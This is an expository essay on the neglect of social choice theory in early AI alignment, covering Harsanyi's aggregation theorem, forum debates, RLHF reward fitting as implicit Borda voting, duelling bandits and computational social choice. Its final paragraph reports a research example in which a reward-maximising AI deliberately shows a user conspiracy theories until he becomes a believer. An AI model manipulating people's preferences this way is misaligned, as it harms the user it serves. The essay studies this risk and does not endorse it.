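The AI will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with a 50% chance of each. An AI that maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off picks B in either case, so x and y each expect a utility of 1. An AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each expects 2. Before they know which choice will come up, both would prefer the AI that maximizes the sum.

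Mennen concluded that a Friendly AI shouldn't have an extra term for equality. People's own utility functions already include their aversion to risk, so he thought a further term would only risk a choice that humanity unanimously opposed. He also warned against trusting intuitions about fairness here, because twice as much utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense doesn't mean twice as much goodness.

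Economists had used much the same fact against Harsanyi. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Sen and others objected to treating the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, partly because utilities based on choices between gambles may not measure welfare. For example, someone might be indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0 and £100 has a utility of 1, then £40 has a utility of 0.5. Perhaps £40 does this person half as much good as £100, or perhaps they just dislike gambling. In the second case, adding up such utilities is not the same as adding up people's welfare. Mennen's warning is therefore a reason to distrust intuitions about distributing utility, but also a reason to doubt that the largest sum is the best outcome.

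His readers also raised objections. One imagined six people who all want the same indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fair. But an AI that satisfies the axioms can't prefer the die roll to every one of its six possible results, because the utility of a lottery is an average, and an average can't be higher than all the numbers in it. If one of the six likes pie slightly more than the others on the AI's scale, the AI will give that person the slice without rolling. The economist Peter Diamond had raised the same objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

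Another reader applied this to bargaining. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants staples, and if they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Neither would agree to an AI that was certain to side with the other, but both would accept a 50–50 lottery. An AI that obeys the axioms can't prefer that lottery to both certain outcomes. Somebody suggested tossing a coin first and then building whichever AI won. The reader accepted that this worked technically, but found it unsatisfying because the two agents would already have worked out a compromise before the AI existed.

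Adding up utilities also requires deciding whose to count. If the AI counts everyone alive on the day it starts, people can gain influence by having more children who share their values, or by killing people who don't. Mennen thought it might be safer to count everyone alive at the time of the comment that raised the problem. Someone else predicted that most people with the skills or money to build such an AI would want more than one seven-billionth of the influence. Mennen replied that they could insist on a scale "blatantly biased" in their favour, which caused no problem in theory because no objectively unbiased scale existed. In practice this is a large concession, because people can still fight over the weights and the theorem provides no way to settle the dispute.

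One commenter proposed using the theorem to test people who wanted to work on Friendly AI. Some would take it as obvious that the AI had to be designed that way, and others would try to break the theorem. He wanted at least a few of the second group on the team, and judging by the thread, there were plenty of such people.

### Yudkowsky's doubts

Two months later, in the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to go wrong if everyone had a utility function and an AI "just added the utility functions", ignoring scale. He later explained that this was his standard first question about any theorem of this kind, though read alone it suggests he thought a plain sum might be good enough.

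Yudkowsky then mentioned results by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. As Yudkowsky described them, it is very hard to avoid outcomes where someone could gain without anyone losing, except by adding utilities in some sense. He called the choice of scale "the big issue" and wasn't sure he accepted the results as a guide to what he actually wanted.

His example was a trade between humans and an AI that wants only paperclips. If the calculation gave the AI a star's worth of paperclips for every small happy being that humans gained, he would want to refuse the trade as unfair, even if humans came out ahead. He thought it might be better to hold an auction in which everyone had the same amount of money to spend on outcomes. That would deal with utility monsters, a philosopher's term for beings that get so much utility from resources that simply maximizing total utility would give them nearly everything.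 It would also raise new questions, such as whether people could pay to prevent an outcome as well as to bring one about. Economists had been studying payment schemes for collective decisions since the early 1970s.

Evidently, neither Yudkowsky nor Wei Dai was using expected utility theory as an excuse to stop thinking about aggregation. In his 2011 reply to lukeprog, Dai doubted that many people saw Arrow's theorem as the main difficulty, since modern economists tended to think in terms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. That fits the idea that expected utility theory made Arrow's theorem look less important, but in the same comment Dai called the problem of combining those utilities open.

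### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also needs everyone to agree on the probabilities. One of Mennen's readers pointed him to more recent economics papers on people with different beliefs, but the results in those papers were mostly negative. Mennen didn't think this mattered much for a Friendly AI, which could replace people's guesses with better estimates of its own.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that if an AI has to serve people according to their own beliefs, they may prefer a policy that is in effect a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects a utility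 of 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it's red and Bob the whole cake when it's green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer the second policy.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, the robot compares $30r$ for giving Alice everything, $30(1-r)$ for giving Bob everything, and 20 for sharing. The colour doesn't affect any of these numbers, so the robot has no reason to favour Alice when it sees red and Bob when it sees green.

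Critch and Russell proved that the weights must change. After each observation, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot saw. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake is then worth 27 and sharing it is still worth 20, so Alice gets the cake. When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion, so Harsanyi's rule is a special case.

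After three independent observations like this one, all in Alice's favor, her weight would be 729 times Bob's, and the robot would almost ignore what he wanted. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the AI is for. If its purpose is to do people good, Mennen's answer seems better, because nobody benefits when a robot acts on beliefs it knows to be false. If its purpose is to get rival companies or states to share one AI instead of building their own, the robot has to keep to the deal they signed, because they will have judged that deal by their own beliefs.

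### How much the theorem explains

In *Complete Class* (2018), Abram Demski endorsed the theorem more strongly than Mennen had. His proof uses the same geometry for a person who doesn't know which world they live in and for a group whose members want different things. The weights are probabilities for the person and each member's influence for the group. He called the result "an extremely strong argument" that groups should decide as utilitarians do, but admitted that something else would have to settle the weights. He also recommended studying voting theory closely, though mainly for ideas to improve theories of individual choice.

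Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people in alignment who argue for aggregating preferences usually appeal to Harsanyi. But the examples they cite, Critch and Russell's paper and Demski's post, are poor evidence of what anybody assumed in 2004 or 2010, because both came out after 2016 and Critch and Russell's main result is that a fixed weighted sum can fail.

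Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticize the weighted sum itself. A person who can't say which of two careers is better may not have complete preferences, in which case no single utility function describes them. Weighing one person's interests against another's is harder still. They argue that even a comparison that seems easy, such as the slight inconvenience of wearing a mask against someone else's severe illness, needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply.

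Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that designers may add up the wrong thing. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total measures how much users would enjoy the model, not whether the company should build it. They suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. More generally, they propose that people negotiate standards for each kind of AI system to follow, much as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road.

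Some of their other objections apply to far more than Harsanyi's rule. They argue that working out and satisfying everyone's preferences would take too much computation, and that no developer has an incentive to build an AI that serves humanity impartially. Both objections would also apply to an AI that held a vote on everything. Their alternative also needs a way to handle disagreement. They reply that people can often run separate systems, but concede that disagreement is more dangerous when one person's AI harms somebody else. A group most needs an aggregation rule in those cases.

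The appeal to Harsanyi has an obvious flaw as an explanation of why early alignment researchers neglected all of social choice theory, because his theorem belongs to that field. Mongin published his paper on the theorem in *Social Choice and Welfare*, and Critch and Russell discuss it under the heading of social choice theory. Anyone who relied on it was therefore using part of the field. The appeal better explains the neglect of voting theory, since a researcher who expects to have cardinal utilities will see little reason to study ballots.

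Expected utility theory may have had a broader influence by shaping what people thought an answer had to look like. Tarleton wanted the extrapolated people to negotiate a combined utility function, lukeprog laid down conditions for the AI's final utility function, and Mennen started from the premise that one was needed. A rule whose results could form a cycle looked dangerous from this point of view. Suppose an AI follows the majority preferences of Condorcet's three voters. If it has A, it will pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, ending up with A again but less money. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* expresses reluctance to allow cycles for this reason, and describes an AI open to such exploitation as an existential risk.

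There is little evidence that all this put people off social choice theory. Most of it comes from a few forum threads from 2011 to 2013, in which objections are at least as prominent as endorsements. Mennen clearly believed that the theorem settled the form of the answer, but he didn't tell anyone to stop reading about alternatives. Muehlhauser and Helm listed interpersonal comparison as an unsolved difficulty in 2012, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought a weighted sum had solved it.

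Some people who started from utilities still arrived at voting theory. In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, a reader called ThrustVectoring tried to make the sum precise by scaling each person's utilities from −1 to 1, adding them up, removing the option with the lowest total, and then rescaling and repeating. Another reader, jacobt, recognised this as a cross between instant runoff and range voting, in which voters give each option a score. He warned that it would probably share a well-known defect of instant runoff, in which an option can lose because some voters ranked it higher.

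## Did machine learning assume a single reward function?

Mennen wanted a Friendly AI to have one utility function because he thought a theorem required it. Machine learning researchers wanted one number per outcome for the more practical reason that their algorithms needed something to maximise. Whoever writes a single reward function for a group has already settled its disagreements, so a researcher who starts from that function has no use for social choice theory.

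Researchers in reinforcement learning nearly always started with a single reward function. But researchers in related areas of machine learning had been borrowing ideas from Arrow, Borda and Condorcet since at least 2000.

### One number per step

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function $R$. The learner looks for a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the standard form for a task with $H$ steps:

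$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The formula has one $R$, which returns one number, and it doesn't specify whose wishes that number represents. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still described existing alignment techniques as modelling human preferences with a single, unchanging reward function.

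A single reward function is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose a robot gives one slice of cake a day to either Ann or Ben, and its owners want the two to end up with equal shares. If the robot's state doesn't include who got the earlier slices, the owners can set only two rewards, one for feeding Ann and one for feeding Ben. If the reward for feeding Ann is higher, the robot always feeds Ann. If the rewards are equal, the robot has no reason to alternate rather than feed Ann every day. The owners can fix this by adding the history to the state, but they first have to realise they need to. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no reward of this kind can express certain natural classes of task, including some with several objectives.

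The reward hypothesis comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In 2004, the year Yudkowsky proposed CEV, Sutton suggested that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions goals must meet for this to be true. They include von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so any reason to doubt that a group should obey those axioms is also a reason to doubt that one reward can represent the group.

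*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward rules out incomparable options, where neither is better and the two aren't equally good, and incommensurable values, which have no common scale. A designer who writes one reward for both Ann and Ben puts their wishes on a common scale, which requires an interpersonal comparison that the designer makes knowingly or not.

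Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It suits alignment because people often find it easier to show what they want than to describe it. But the usual version assumes that one reward function explains all the behaviour. Suppose two people share a thermostat, and one always sets it to 18 degrees while the other, just as often, sets it to 24. A program that assumes a single user who has one favourite temperature but sets it imprecisely will estimate the favourite at about 21 degrees, which neither person has ever chosen.

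Some researchers avoided this mistake. In 2011 Monica Babeş and colleagues published a method that sorts demonstrations into groups and fits a separate reward to each. In the thermostat example, this method could find both favourite temperatures, but it has no way to choose between them.

### Social choice in other parts of machine learning

Designers of recommender systems had to combine many people's opinions from the start. In *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000) studied collaborative filtering, which uses other users' ratings to predict how one user would rate a film. They treated the prediction method as an aggregation rule and asked which rules meet four conditions modelled on Arrow's.

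Three of these are versions of universal domain, the weak Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence means, for example, that nobody's opinion of *Waterworld* affects whether the system recommends *Ishtar* above *The Apartment* to a user who hasn't rated any of the three. The fourth condition is that the order must not depend on the rating scale each person uses. One critic scored films out of 100, for instance, while Roger Ebert gave a thumbs up or down.

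They proved that when the user has more than two films left to rate, the only rules that meet all four conditions copy the preferences of one other person. That person is a dictator in Arrow's sense, though a fairly benign one, since the system can choose a different dictator for each user, such as whoever agrees with them most about films they have both seen. If the rule may also compare the sizes of different people's rating gaps, it can use a weighted average, as many real systems already did. Pennock and colleagues also derived the weighted average from Harsanyi's theorem.

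They weren't the first in AI to use Arrow's theorem. They credit Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman, who applied it in 1991 to conflicts between the default rules that a reasoning program follows. One of them, Eric Horvitz, later became president of the main association of AI researchers and convened a panel in 2008–09 on the long-term future of AI. So at least one prominent person thinking about AI's long-term future had published on Arrow's theorem.

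Web search was another early case. In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (2001), Dwork, Kumar and colleagues wanted to merge the results of several search engines into one list that spammers would find hard to manipulate. They treated the engines as voters and the web pages as candidates, so there were few voters and a huge number of candidates, the reverse of a normal election.

Dwork and colleagues favoured John Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs. For Condorcet's three voters, the ranking A, B, C disagrees with the first ballot on no pairs and with each of the others on two, for a total of four. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also total four, and all other rankings total five, so Kemeny's rule turns the cycle into a three-way tie. Dwork and colleagues proved that finding the best ranking is NP-hard even with four search engines,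 which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast for long lists. They also developed quicker approximations.

Kemeny's rule also helps against spam. If a majority of engines ranks each legitimate page above each spam page, the combined list puts all the legitimate pages first, so a spammer gains little by fooling a minority of engines. *Trust-based Recommendation Systems* (2008) similarly applied five conditions inspired by social choice theory to recommendations that depend on whom each user trusts.

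### Duels without a winner

The work closest to reinforcement learning was on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payouts, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In 2009 Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced duelling bandits, where the learner picks two options and finds out only which one won. A search engine can compare two rankings of the same results this way by mixing them and seeing which ranking's links a user clicks.

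Without payouts, researchers had to decide what "best" meant. Most early algorithms looked for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. But *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) noted that problems without a Condorcet winner come up regularly in practice.

Their solution was to choose at random, using a lottery over options called a "von Neumann winner", which has at least an even chance of beating any single option. They showed that such a lottery always exists. For Condorcet's three voters, it picks A, B and C with equal probability. Against B, for example, A wins two thirds of the time, C wins one third, and B ties with itself, which averages to one half.

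Dudík and colleagues presented this as a new idea, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it matches a rule in a 1984 paper by the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn. So even machine learning researchers who discussed Condorcet and Borda by name could miss part of the older literature.

Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, preferred the Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of winning a duel. They imagined a contest between T-shirt designs in which one design beats each of the others 51% of the time. A second design loses to the first 51% of the time but beats all the others every time. With ten designs, the first has an average win rate of 51% and the second has one of about 94%. The first is the Condorcet winner, but Jamieson and colleagues thought the second should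 clearly win.

The two approaches often disagree on real data too. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) compares the Borda winner with the Copeland winner, the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. The two winners overlapped in only about 51% of the preference sets examined.

A practical advantage of the Borda winner is that a learner can find it by treating the duelling problem as an ordinary bandit problem with a single reward. To estimate an option's Borda score, the learner can match it against a randomly chosen rival and count a win as a reward of 1. Jamieson and colleagues explicitly described this as a way to find the Borda winner, so their readers knew which voting rule the reward was based on.

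### Scores from votes, and rewards in lists

Computational social choice supplied an even closer precedent for reward learning. In *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) assumed that each option has a true score and that each voter ranks the options after perceiving those scores with some random error. Their method chooses the scores that make the observed ballots most likely. They tried it on election data and on people's rankings of sushi. With enough data, a model with normally distributed errors fitted both datasets better than the Plackett–Luce model did. The Bradley–Terry model explains pairwise comparisons by giving each option one hidden score, and Plackett–Luce extends it to full rankings.

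Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a list of numbers, one for each objective. By 2013 the field was large enough for Diederik Roijers, Peter Vamplew and two colleagues to publish a long survey of it. If each objective is a different person's welfare, the learner can look for all the policies that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. Somebody still has to choose among those policies, but at least the choice is visible.

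Defenders of a single reward reply that a designer can combine the objectives in advance. *Reward is enough* (2021), by Sutton and three co-authors, argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, among other things, and treats multi-objective methods as answers to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this.

Mennen's three options, which gave two people utilities of 0 and 4, 1 and 1, or 4 and 0, show one difficulty with weighted combinations. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise of 1 and 1 always scores 1, while one of the extreme options always scores at least 2. No choice of weights makes the AI pick the compromise, so a designer who wanted it would need something other than a weighted sum.

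Nine years after the survey was published, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) took the argument to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

### One reward from many contractors

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning from people's comparisons practical for modern neural networks. It came out just after the period of neglect, but it shows how a single reward can absorb several people's opinions, and developers later applied its approach to language models.

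The method runs three processes at the same time. An agent acts in a simulated world, such as an Atari game. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better clip. A neural network learns a reward that would explain the person's choices, and the agent trains to maximise that reward.

Contractors made most of the comparisons, spending three to five seconds on each after reading a task description of one or two sentences. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that had the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

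Christiano and colleagues refer to "the human" when describing their method, although several contractors supplied judgments. Each entry in their database contains two clips and a judgment comparing them, but doesn't record who made it. If a contractor couldn't compare two clips, the researchers left that answer out, so the reward function was never trained on the kind of incomparable options that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* describes.

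"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) combined several learned rewards, but not the rewards of different people. It trained three reward networks on random samples of the same pooled comparisons, put each network's output on a standard scale and averaged the results, only to make the estimate more reliable. Training one network per contractor and averaging those would have raised the problem of interpersonal comparison.

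The paper's reference list includes Bradley and Terry's 1952 article, Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It contains nothing on social choice, rank aggregation, duelling bandits or multi-objective reinforcement learning. The omission didn't harm the backflip training, because everyone involved wanted the robot to do the same thing.

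### The voting rule inside the fit

Suppose people compare options from a fixed list, comparing each pair equally often, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share who prefer $y$ to $z$. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score $r$ and predicts that this share will be $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ rises from 0 to 1. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. In the unrestricted case, any combination of scores is allowed.

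What happens if we raise the score of $y$ slightly? For each rival $z$, the logarithm of the likelihood changes in proportion to the true share minus the predicted share, $P(y \succ z) - \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$. At the best fit no small change can help, so these gaps must cancel out over all the rivals:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

Dividing the left side by the number of rivals gives the average win rate of $y$, which is its Borda score. The model must therefore get every option's average win rate right, even if it is wrong about individual pairs.

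We finish the proof by counting each option as tying with itself, which adds one half to both sides. The right side is now a sum over all the options, so it depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$, and it rises whenever $r(y)$ rises. An option with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score. Halpern and colleagues give this proof in their 2026 survey, and it shows that ranking options by reward gives the same order as the Borda rule.

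The proof assumes that the best scores are finite. Azari Soufiani and colleagues explain the condition for this, which the mathematician L. R. Ford found. However we split the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that somebody prefers to an option in the other. Otherwise, moving the two groups' scores further apart always improves the fit, so no finite scores are best.

For example, suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to each of the other answers, and its average win rate against them is 60%. Answer b wins 40% of the time against a and always beats c, so its average is 70%. Answer c wins 40% of the time against a and never beats b, so its average is 20%. The fitted reward therefore ranks b first.

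Setting c's reward to 0, the best fit gives a about 1.24 and b about 1.55. These rewards lead to the following predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share preferring the first | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 42% |
| a against c | 60% | 78% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

The model wrongly predicts that most people prefer b to a. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the fit already uses the exact shares. The errors balance as the proof requires. For a, the two predictions average 60%, the same as the two actual shares.

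Choosing b isn't obviously a mistake, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Someone designing a chatbot for a divided public might choose the rule because they want broadly acceptable answers.

The result also depends on which answers people compare. Without c, a would have won by 60% to 40%. If the program draws both answers in each comparison at random from a pool, b comes first only when c makes up more than a fifth of the pool. If a language model produced three near-copies of a and three of b for every c, c would make up a seventh of the pool and a would come first, even though no one's opinion of the three answers had changed.

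### From chess to chatbots

The central equation in the proof is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 used the same model to rate chess players from their game results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952, as did Ford, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the model was correct, meaning that the comparisons came from one hidden score per option. In that case, the Borda ranking is the true ranking.

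The equation becomes a result about voting only when the model is wrong because people really disagree. Anderson and colleagues published a version for that case, close to the modern one, in 2009. When Christiano and colleagues published their method in 2017, the basic mathematics was 88 years old and the 2009 version was eight years old. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023.

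Real reward models don't meet the proof's conditions. A neural network must score answers outside its training data, so it can't set every score freely. In 2024 Ge and colleagues showed that when the reward is a linear function of an answer's features, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another even though every voter prefers the second. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to some small neural networks.

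Roughly, disagreements limit how strongly the model can respond to any feature, so comparisons that are common or involve very different answers affect the fit most. If two answers are nearly the same, the model can give a higher reward to the one everyone considers worse. The Borda rule never violates a unanimous preference, so a restricted reward model can be worse in this respect than the voting rule it resembles.

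### Disagreement as noise

Researchers who fit one score to conflicting comparisons usually regard the conflicts as mistakes. This view goes back to Condorcet, who assumed that there is a correct ranking and that each voter is more likely than not to get any pair right. Under these assumptions, Kemeny's rule finds the ranking most likely to be correct. Dwork and colleagues applied this argument to search engines, which is reasonable if some pages really are better answers to a query.

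Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a contractor responds at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. Half of those random responses are correct by luck, so the model never predicts more than 95% agreement. If 5% of contractors firmly disagreed with the rest about a pair of clips, the assumed random responses could fully account for the disagreement.

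Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, objects that people can legitimately differ because they have different values or priorities, so their answers may not be noisy estimates of a common truth. She recommends choosing an aggregation rule by the conditions it satisfies, as Arrow did.

Pooled comparisons can't always show whether people disagree or just answer inconsistently. If 60% of answers favour a over b, everybody may slightly prefer a and often waver, or 60% of people may firmly prefer a and the rest b. A developer who kept track of who gave each answer could tell these apart by asking the same people again or by looking for patterns across questions. In the example with three answers, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers a to c, and independent slips wouldn't produce such a neat pattern.

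Some developers first clean their data by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the implicit rule from Borda's to Copeland's. In the example, a wins both of its head-to-head contests, so it would now come first instead of b.

### Why nobody had to notice

Assuming a single reward function can't have caused much of the neglect before 2016. Yudkowsky, Tarleton and Goertzel weren't fitting reward functions to people's comparisons, and the forum arguments about Arrow's theorem concerned utility functions. The habits of machine learning also didn't stop Pennock, Dwork or the duelling-bandit researchers from using social choice theory when they needed it.

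The assumption of a single reward function better explains why researchers who learned rewards from people didn't realise that they needed social choice theory too. Duelling-bandit researchers had designed algorithms to find a Condorcet winner, then found search data that had none, so they had to discuss what "best" should mean. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model rarely forces that discussion. Given Condorcet's three voters, the model assigns all three options the same score, and an agent can train on those scores as usual. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that training can implement a voting rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

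When labellers disagree, the main symptom is that the model fits the data less well, which looks the same as careless labelling. Christiano and colleagues listed inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason why human feedback sometimes did worse than simulated feedback on Atari games, and suggested that a better process for outsourcing the labels might help. That diagnosis was sensible for Atari games, but it would be wrong for the college-advice chatbot, because its users disagree about what they need and better labelling would not change that.

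## Did computational social choice study only elections and resource allocation?

A specialist in voting rules could have told Christiano and colleagues what else the contractors' inconsistency might mean. The last of the three usual explanations for the neglect is that these specialists were busy with elections and resource allocation. That describes most of their published work fairly well, but it explains less of the neglect than it seems to, because other people can apply a field's results to problems the field itself didn't study.

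### What the field worked on

Computational social choice got its name in 2006, when the organisers of the COMSOC workshop in Amsterdam used the term to define a research area. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) lists some precursors. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published an algorithm for matching two groups, such as junior doctors and hospitals, so that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. In the late 1980s John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied how much computation it takes to find an election's winner or to manipulate the result.

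Endriss reports in *The 1st international workshop on computational social choice* that the workshop had 80 participants and accepted 38 of the 48 papers submitted. Judging by the titles listed in COMSOC's *1st International Workshop on Computational Social Choice* (2006), about half of the papers concerned voting, around five were about dividing things fairly, and three were about combining judgments.

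Three of the 38 papers studied the same voting rule, proposed by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) in 1876. It elects the option that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent options on voters' ballots to beat every rival head to head. For Condorcet's three voters, each option needs one swap, so the rule gives a three-way tie. With many options, finding Dodgson's winner is NP-hard, like finding Kemeny's ranking.

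Researchers also hoped that computational difficulty could deter manipulation. Gibbard and Satterthwaite had proved that under nearly every voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, but the voter still has to find a lie that works. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues report in *A Short Introduction to Computational Social Choice* that finding one is NP-hard under the single transferable vote (instant runoff, when there is one winner). But NP-hardness only guarantees that some cases are hard, and Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm soon showed that, under mild assumptions, no voting rule is hard to manipulate on average. Researchers kept studying manipulation anyway, and COMSOC's *Fourth International Workshop on Computational Social Choice* (2012) included at least four papers on it.

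By 2016 the field was large enough for a handbook by 36 contributors. After the introduction, its chapters divide as follows:

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 9 | Voting rules, manipulation, bribery, large sets of options, incomplete information |
| Fair allocation | 3 | Dividing goods that can or can't be split |
| Coalition formation | 3 | Matching, group membership, weighted votes |
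| Additional topics | 3 | Judgment aggregation, internet rankings, knockout tournaments |

Voting and fair allocation take up 12 of the 18 chapters, so "elections and resource allocation" covers about two thirds of the book.

Computational social choice also studied judgment aggregation, which combines several people's judgments on related questions. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge finds both, another finds only a valid contract, and the third finds only a breach. A majority then finds that the contract was valid, and a majority finds that the defendant breached it, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. An AI that took each of its beliefs from a majority of experts could contradict itself in the same way.

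The word "elections" is also misleading for the voting chapters, because their theorems apply to lists of rankings, whether those rank politicians, web pages or a chatbot's answers. One chapter treats votes as noisy estimates of a correct answer, which is how most researchers later treated labellers' comparisons.

### Voting among machines

AI researchers had applied voting theory to machine decisions well before the Amsterdam workshop. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, imagined several software agents that must agree on what state to put the world in. They cited Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and looked for a method that would give the agents no reason to lie.

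They chose a scheme that E. H. Clarke had published in 1971. Each agent declares how much every state is worth to it, and the state with the highest total wins. Any agent whose declaration changed the result pays a tax equal to the loss it caused the others. In one of their examples, five agents choose among three states, and the totals are −19, −10 and 29, so the third state wins. Without agent 2, the totals would have been 17, −22 and 5. The first state would have beaten the third by 12, so agent 2 pays a tax of 12.

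Agent 2 still prefers this outcome, because the third state is worth 60 more to it than the first. If it had cared much less and exaggerated, it would have risked a tax larger than its gain. An agent therefore does best by declaring its true values, whatever the other agents declare.

The method requires that nobody in the group receive the tax. Ephrati and Rosenschein show why with three agents who would pay no tax if they were all honest. One agent can lie so that the group picks a state worth 1 less to the liar, but the other two then pay 4 in tax between them. If all three shared the tax equally, the liar would gain a third of a unit overall. Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore proposed giving the money to agents outside the voting group. This wouldn't work for an AI like CEV, which is supposed to serve everyone alive, because nobody would be outside the group.

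They also asked where the options come from. They saw that the same agents could reach very different decisions depending on which states were up for a vote. Their program builds the options out of the agents' goals, taking as many as can be true together. It doesn't calculate the best compromise from those goals, because an agent could then gain by declaring false ones.

This was not alignment research, since the agents already have goals and nobody asks whether those goals match what their owners want. But Clarke's scheme was designed for people, and it would work the same way if an AI used it to choose between plans that affect people. Ephrati and Rosenschein presented a detailed scheme similar to Yudkowsky's auction at a major AI conference 22 years before he suggested his.

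### A policy for people who change their minds

*Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) came even closer to the methods of alignment research because it used Markov decision processes, the usual framework for reinforcement learning. Its example was MoveOn, an American advocacy group with more than five million members. The group's staff repeatedly choose a cause to campaign for, and each campaign changes what the members care about.

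In their model, a state is a complete preference profile and an action is the choice of a cause. Each member's ranking then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the current ranking and the chosen cause. A policy assigns a cause to every possible preference profile. That makes it an aggregation rule, so the conditions social choice theorists place on rules also apply to policies.

The designer adds a reward function, for example one that favours reaching a consensus. But the policy with the highest reward may violate basic conditions, so Parkes and Procaccia looked for the best policy among those that satisfy them. The large number of states makes this difficult. Ten members ranking three causes have $6^{10}$ possible profiles, about 60 million. If all the members react to campaigns in the same way, the program only needs to track how many hold each ranking, which reduces the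 number of states to 3,003.

An AI that can change people's preferences raises a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. The AI loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. If it has more than two steps and maximises his total satisfaction, judged at each step by the preferences he has then, it will turn him into a believer.

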